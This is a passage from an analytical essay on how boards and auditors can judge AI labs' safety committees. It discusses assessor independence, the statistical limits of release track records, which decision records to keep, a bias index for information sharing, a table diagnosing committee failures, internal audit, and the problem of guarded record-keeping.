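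Publication is also a slow remedy. If an assessor finds a serious fault a week before launch and the lab asks for a month's delay in publication, the public will learn of the fault after people have started using the model. This could happen even if the lab treats the assessor fairly at every step.

Anthropic and OpenAI also picked their assessors, and an assessor may worry that it won't be invited back if it is too harsh, even if it takes no money. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni, they wrote a letter to its oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They feared that the company would use the dismissals to end or narrow its work with METR, and asked it to keep Altman's promise of 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. METR was among the assessors in November, so OpenAI had not ended that work. Whether OpenAI narrowed it depends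 on the agreed scope.

Labs could follow the Gujarat experiment by paying into a common fund that assigns assessors for fixed terms, with a second team repeating a sample of the first team's checks. Few organisations can do this work, so choosing assessors at random would make little difference at present, but a fixed term that the lab cannot cut short would already help.

The most promising arrangement would connect the assessors, who can see what is happening but cannot stop a release, to a committee that has a veto. A committee like Kolter's needs this connection because it has little means of seeing for itself. A lab could require assessors to send any serious finding to the committee on the day they make it, without going through management, and bar the release until the committee has answered in writing. To limit delay, the first halt could expire after 14 days unless the committee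 renews it and gives reasons. The right to request a delay in publication should not apply to these messages.

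## Finding out from the records which failure occurred

A board member or outside assessor with access to a safety committee's files still has to work out whether the committee decides well. What happened after its releases is little help when disasters are rare.

### Why ten harmless releases prove little

If each release carries a 5 per cent chance of serious harm, ten releases will pass without serious harm 60 per cent of the time (0.95^10). If the chance is 10 per cent, ten releases will pass without serious harm 35 per cent of the time. After ten harmless releases, a board member who initially thought the two levels of risk equally likely should therefore be only 63 per cent sure that she has the safer committee.

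An investigator would have to see 59 harmless releases in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the risk of harm is below 5 per cent per release. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days. At that pace, this would take almost 18 years, and the committee's members and the models would have changed many times by then.

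One disaster is a good reason to investigate, but it too barely distinguishes the two committees. Over ten releases, the committee with the 5 per cent risk has a 40 per cent chance of at least one harmful release, and the other has a 65 per cent chance. Asking the members doesn't help much either, since the Dutch board members were about as satisfied with wrong decisions as with right ones. An auditor therefore has to judge how the committee reached its decisions, and can do so only from records made at the time.

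### Which records to ask for

An auditor needs five records of each decision:

- **Private judgements.** Each member's estimate of the risk and main reason, written before the meeting.
- **An inventory of facts.** A list of the important facts and who knew each one beforehand.
- **Minutes.** Which facts came up, who raised them and what the others replied.
- **The standard of proof.** What the lab had said it would require, in the version that existed before the test results came in.
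- **The decision.** The reasons, any dissent and the name of the person who decided.

Few committees are likely to have the inventory. A secretary could compile one from members' notes and the log of who opened which report, but would have to do it before the meeting, because people who know that a release went wrong tend to remember having had doubts about it.

OpenAI already has to write down part of this, because its governance framework requires a justification for accepting a model's risks and the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose models, also requires companies to describe how they made the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. OpenAI does not mention that requirement in its public framework, which summarizes a longer document.

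Under the code, companies must keep track of their key decisions, but they may wait until the EU's AI Office asks before compiling the information in one place. Someone who compiles a file a year later can make the decision look tidier than it was, even without meaning to. An auditor should therefore ask for the original documents with their dates.

The conditions in the justification give the auditor something to check without waiting for a disaster. Suppose a committee approves each of ten releases on the condition that nobody publishes a reliable way around the model's filter, and each time members estimate a 10 per cent chance that someone will do so within a month. If someone does so after five of the ten releases, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because a true 10 per cent risk would produce five or more cases only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Ten releases are enough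 to reveal bad judgement about common events, but not about catastrophes.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that an auditor search unredacted committee minutes for a deployment that went ahead despite an unresolved concern or a dissenting view. She can also look for cases in which the safety framework halted or substantially changed a decision, and check cryptographically that the model the lab released is the one its testers evaluated.

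That last check matters because an organization can keep good records and still manage its risks badly. Gomez and colleagues give the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. Before the breach, Equifax had documented its risks and its procedures for handling incidents, but it had not patched vulnerabilities it knew about.

### A worked example

Take the three reviewers who each knew four facts in favour of releasing a model and two of the six facts against it. They voted for release. According to the minutes, they raised all four of the shared facts but only two of the six unshared ones. The rates are 4/4, or 1.00, and 2/6, or 0.33. The bias index is the shared rate divided by the sum of both rates:

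1.00 / (1.00 + 0.33) = 0.75

An index of 0.50 means no bias, because the group raised shared and unshared facts at the same rate. In the pilot-selection experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found an average index of 0.59. Their groups raised 79 per cent of the shared facts and 55 per cent of the unshared ones.

The reviewers' score is not evidence that anyone held back. If each reviewer has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, as in the earlier calculation, the index is about 0.66 because any of the three can mention a shared fact. Such a committee would score 0.75 or more by chance in about a third of its meetings.

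A single meeting contains too few facts for a reliable score. Two of six unshared facts raised is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from 4 to 78 per cent. Ten similar meetings, with 20 of 60 raised, would narrow the range to roughly 23 to 46 per cent. Minutes also contain mistakes, and if the secretary left out one unshared fact, the true index was 0.67. Even the trained coders in the pilot experiment, who worked from video, agreed on only 87 per cent of statements.

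The auditor should look at the rates at which the committee raised shared and unshared facts, as well as the index. A committee that raises one in ten of each scores 0.50, which indicates no bias, even though it left out 90% of the facts its members had. In the pilot experiment, the amount of discussion also explained more of the benefit of disagreement than the reduction in bias did.

The index also doesn't measure how much each fact matters. One of the four missing facts might reveal a way around every safeguard, or all four might be trivial. An auditor can change the score just by counting one complicated fact as three.

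Whoever raised the two unshared facts, every reviewer left knowing four facts in favour of release and at most four against. If the facts mattered equally, the missing ones are enough to explain why nobody opposed the release, so the auditor need not assume that anyone gave in to pressure. If the reviewers had raised all six and still voted for release, the index would have been 0.50, and she would have to ask how they weighed what they heard.

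### From the trace to the failure

Most traces have an innocent explanation too, so the auditor needs a further check before she names a failure.

| Failure | Trace in the records | Innocent explanation | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning never reached the committee | A finding in the testers' log is missing from the committee's papers | Engineers had fixed the problem | Look for a retest, and ask who left the finding out |
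| Members did not pool what they knew | Facts in the inventory are missing from the minutes | The secretary left them out, or members had already discussed them by email | Ask the other members whether they knew each fact when they voted |
| A member gave in to pressure | She privately wrote 30 per cent, then voted for release without objecting | A new fact persuaded her | Ask her in private which fact it was, and look for it in the minutes |
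| The chair steered the discussion | Second estimates moved towards the chair's view | The chair had the best evidence | Compare meetings in which the chair spoke first and last |
| The committee gave a warning too little weight | The minutes contain an objection but no answer | Members had dealt with it earlier | Ask which evidence outweighed it, and whether that evidence bears on the objection |
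| Everyone had the same blind spot | All the private estimates are low and give the same reason | The evidence was strong | Give the file to a qualified outsider without the committee's verdict |
| The standard of proof slipped | The reasons refer to an easier test than the one written beforehand | The lab had learned that the old test was a poor one | Apply the tests for drift, starting with the date of the first draft |
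| Someone bypassed or overruled the committee | A model is in use without a recommendation, or against one | The model was exempt, or new evidence arrived later | Find the signed exemption or the written reasons, and check their dates |

The bottom of the table is a sensible place to start, because there is little point in studying the discussion if the committee never saw the model. Checking this by comparing the list of models in use with the list of committee decisions may take an afternoon.

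The third row is probably the hardest to judge, because the records can show the same two numbers for a member who gave in and a member who changed her mind for good reasons. Anthropic's staff survey left a similar record, and outsiders could question the final 0 of 16 only because the company had also published the original answers.

An auditor should apply the table to a random sample of decisions, including releases that did no harm, preferably without knowing how each decision turned out. This would avoid the selection and hindsight problems that weaken Janis's cases.

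### Who should do the audit

Large companies usually give this kind of work to internal audit, a team of employees or contractors that checks how the company manages its risks and reports to the board instead of management. Schuett (2023) argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI companies should have such a team. The EU code calls for companies to make someone, such as a head of internal audit, responsible for assuring the board that their risk management is adequate.

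It is hard to tell how far AI companies have got with internal auditing. The part of OpenAI's governance framework that allocates responsibility mentions legal and compliance reviews but no internal audit function. Microsoft says its framework is subject to independent internal audit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such documents, gave Microsoft half marks for this because it is unclear whether the auditors examine the risk controls or only check that staff followed the procedure.

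Internal auditors can see secret material without taking it outside the company, but they are judging their own employer. Some may also have helped design the controls they now check. Gomez and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period for these auditors and favour a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists.

Outsiders face a separate difficulty because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information. The report recommends that audits cover how companies make safety decisions as well as the products they release.

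Audits are also slow. Gomez and colleagues think a yearly review suits governance, which changes less often than models do. They also recommend rapid reviews, which take six to eight weeks, after events such as a deployment without the required safety sign-off. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, so a rapid review begun on the day of the announcement would have finished after the release. Audits can therefore improve later decisions, but a committee still needs other safeguards while it is making a decision.

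### Whether audits and logs improve later decisions

The best evidence that audits change behaviour comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Audit and feedback* reviewed 292 randomised trials of measuring health professionals' work against a standard and giving them the results. The professionals met the standard more often, by a median of 2.7 percentage points and a weighted average of 6.2 points. A quarter of the measured results showed no improvement or got worse.

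Feedback seemed to work better when it concerned the individual and not the team, came from a respected colleague and included a plan of action. For example, a safety committee's auditor could privately tell a member that over the past year she raised three of the 11 facts that only she knew, and suggest that she speak before the general discussion. But most of the trials measured things like prescribing, where doctors know what good practice is. A release decision has no such standard, so the benefit could well be smaller.

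Some weaker evidence comes from companies. Carcello, Eulerich and colleagues (2020), in *Are internal audits associated with reductions in perceived risk?*, found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. This is only somewhat encouraging, because an audit may lower a manager's perception of risk without lowering the risk itself.

Direct evidence on decision logs is lacking. The nearest research tests whether people judge better when they expect to justify how they reached a judgement (process accountability), and the results are mixed. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability consistently helped in fairly simple tasks, compared with making people answer for results, but not in complex tasks where the meaning of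 one clue depends on the others. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2023) found no benefit.

A release decision looks more like the complex tasks. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) adds that most earlier studies used stable tasks, in which careful work fairly reliably leads to good results. Someone judging a new kind of model cannot count on that. A lab should therefore not expect members to think better just because they must fill in a log. The stronger reason to keep a log is that an auditor cannot tell the failures in the table apart without it, and a lab that misdiagnoses a failure will probably choose the wrong remedy.

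### Guarded records

The most serious objection to relying on the records is that people write less honestly when they expect to be read later. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee became less willing to disagree openly once they knew transcripts would be published, and lab employees also have to worry about lawsuits.

In August 2024 a federal judge, Amit Mehta, ruled against Google, which owns Google DeepMind, in an antitrust case. He wrote that the company had trained its employees, "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence". The Star's *In landmark Google ruling, a warning to companies about preserving evidence* (2024) reports that employees added lawyers to messages and marked the messages as privileged, which can keep them out of court. Google also deleted staff chats after 24 hours unless someone chose to keep them. The ABA Journal adds that Google continued deleting chats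 after receiving a notice to preserve evidence. Google denied mishandling evidence and changed its chat policy in 2023, and Mehta imposed no sanctions. The case did not concern AI safety, but employees who have learned to avoid putting damaging statements in writing are unlikely to stop when they join a safety committee.

A lab can reduce the problem but not remove it. A record of numbers and short reasons is less embarrassing than a transcript, and a secretary can keep the private estimates from managers and show them only to the auditor. The lab should also keep the estimates out of decisions about pay and promotion. Members will still know that the lab cannot promise a court will never see them.

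The auditor should check whether members have become guarded about what they write down. If no private estimate in 20 decisions is above 5 per cent, but engineers describe serious doubts when she interviews them, she should stop relying on the estimates and find out what members think will happen to someone who records a higher number.
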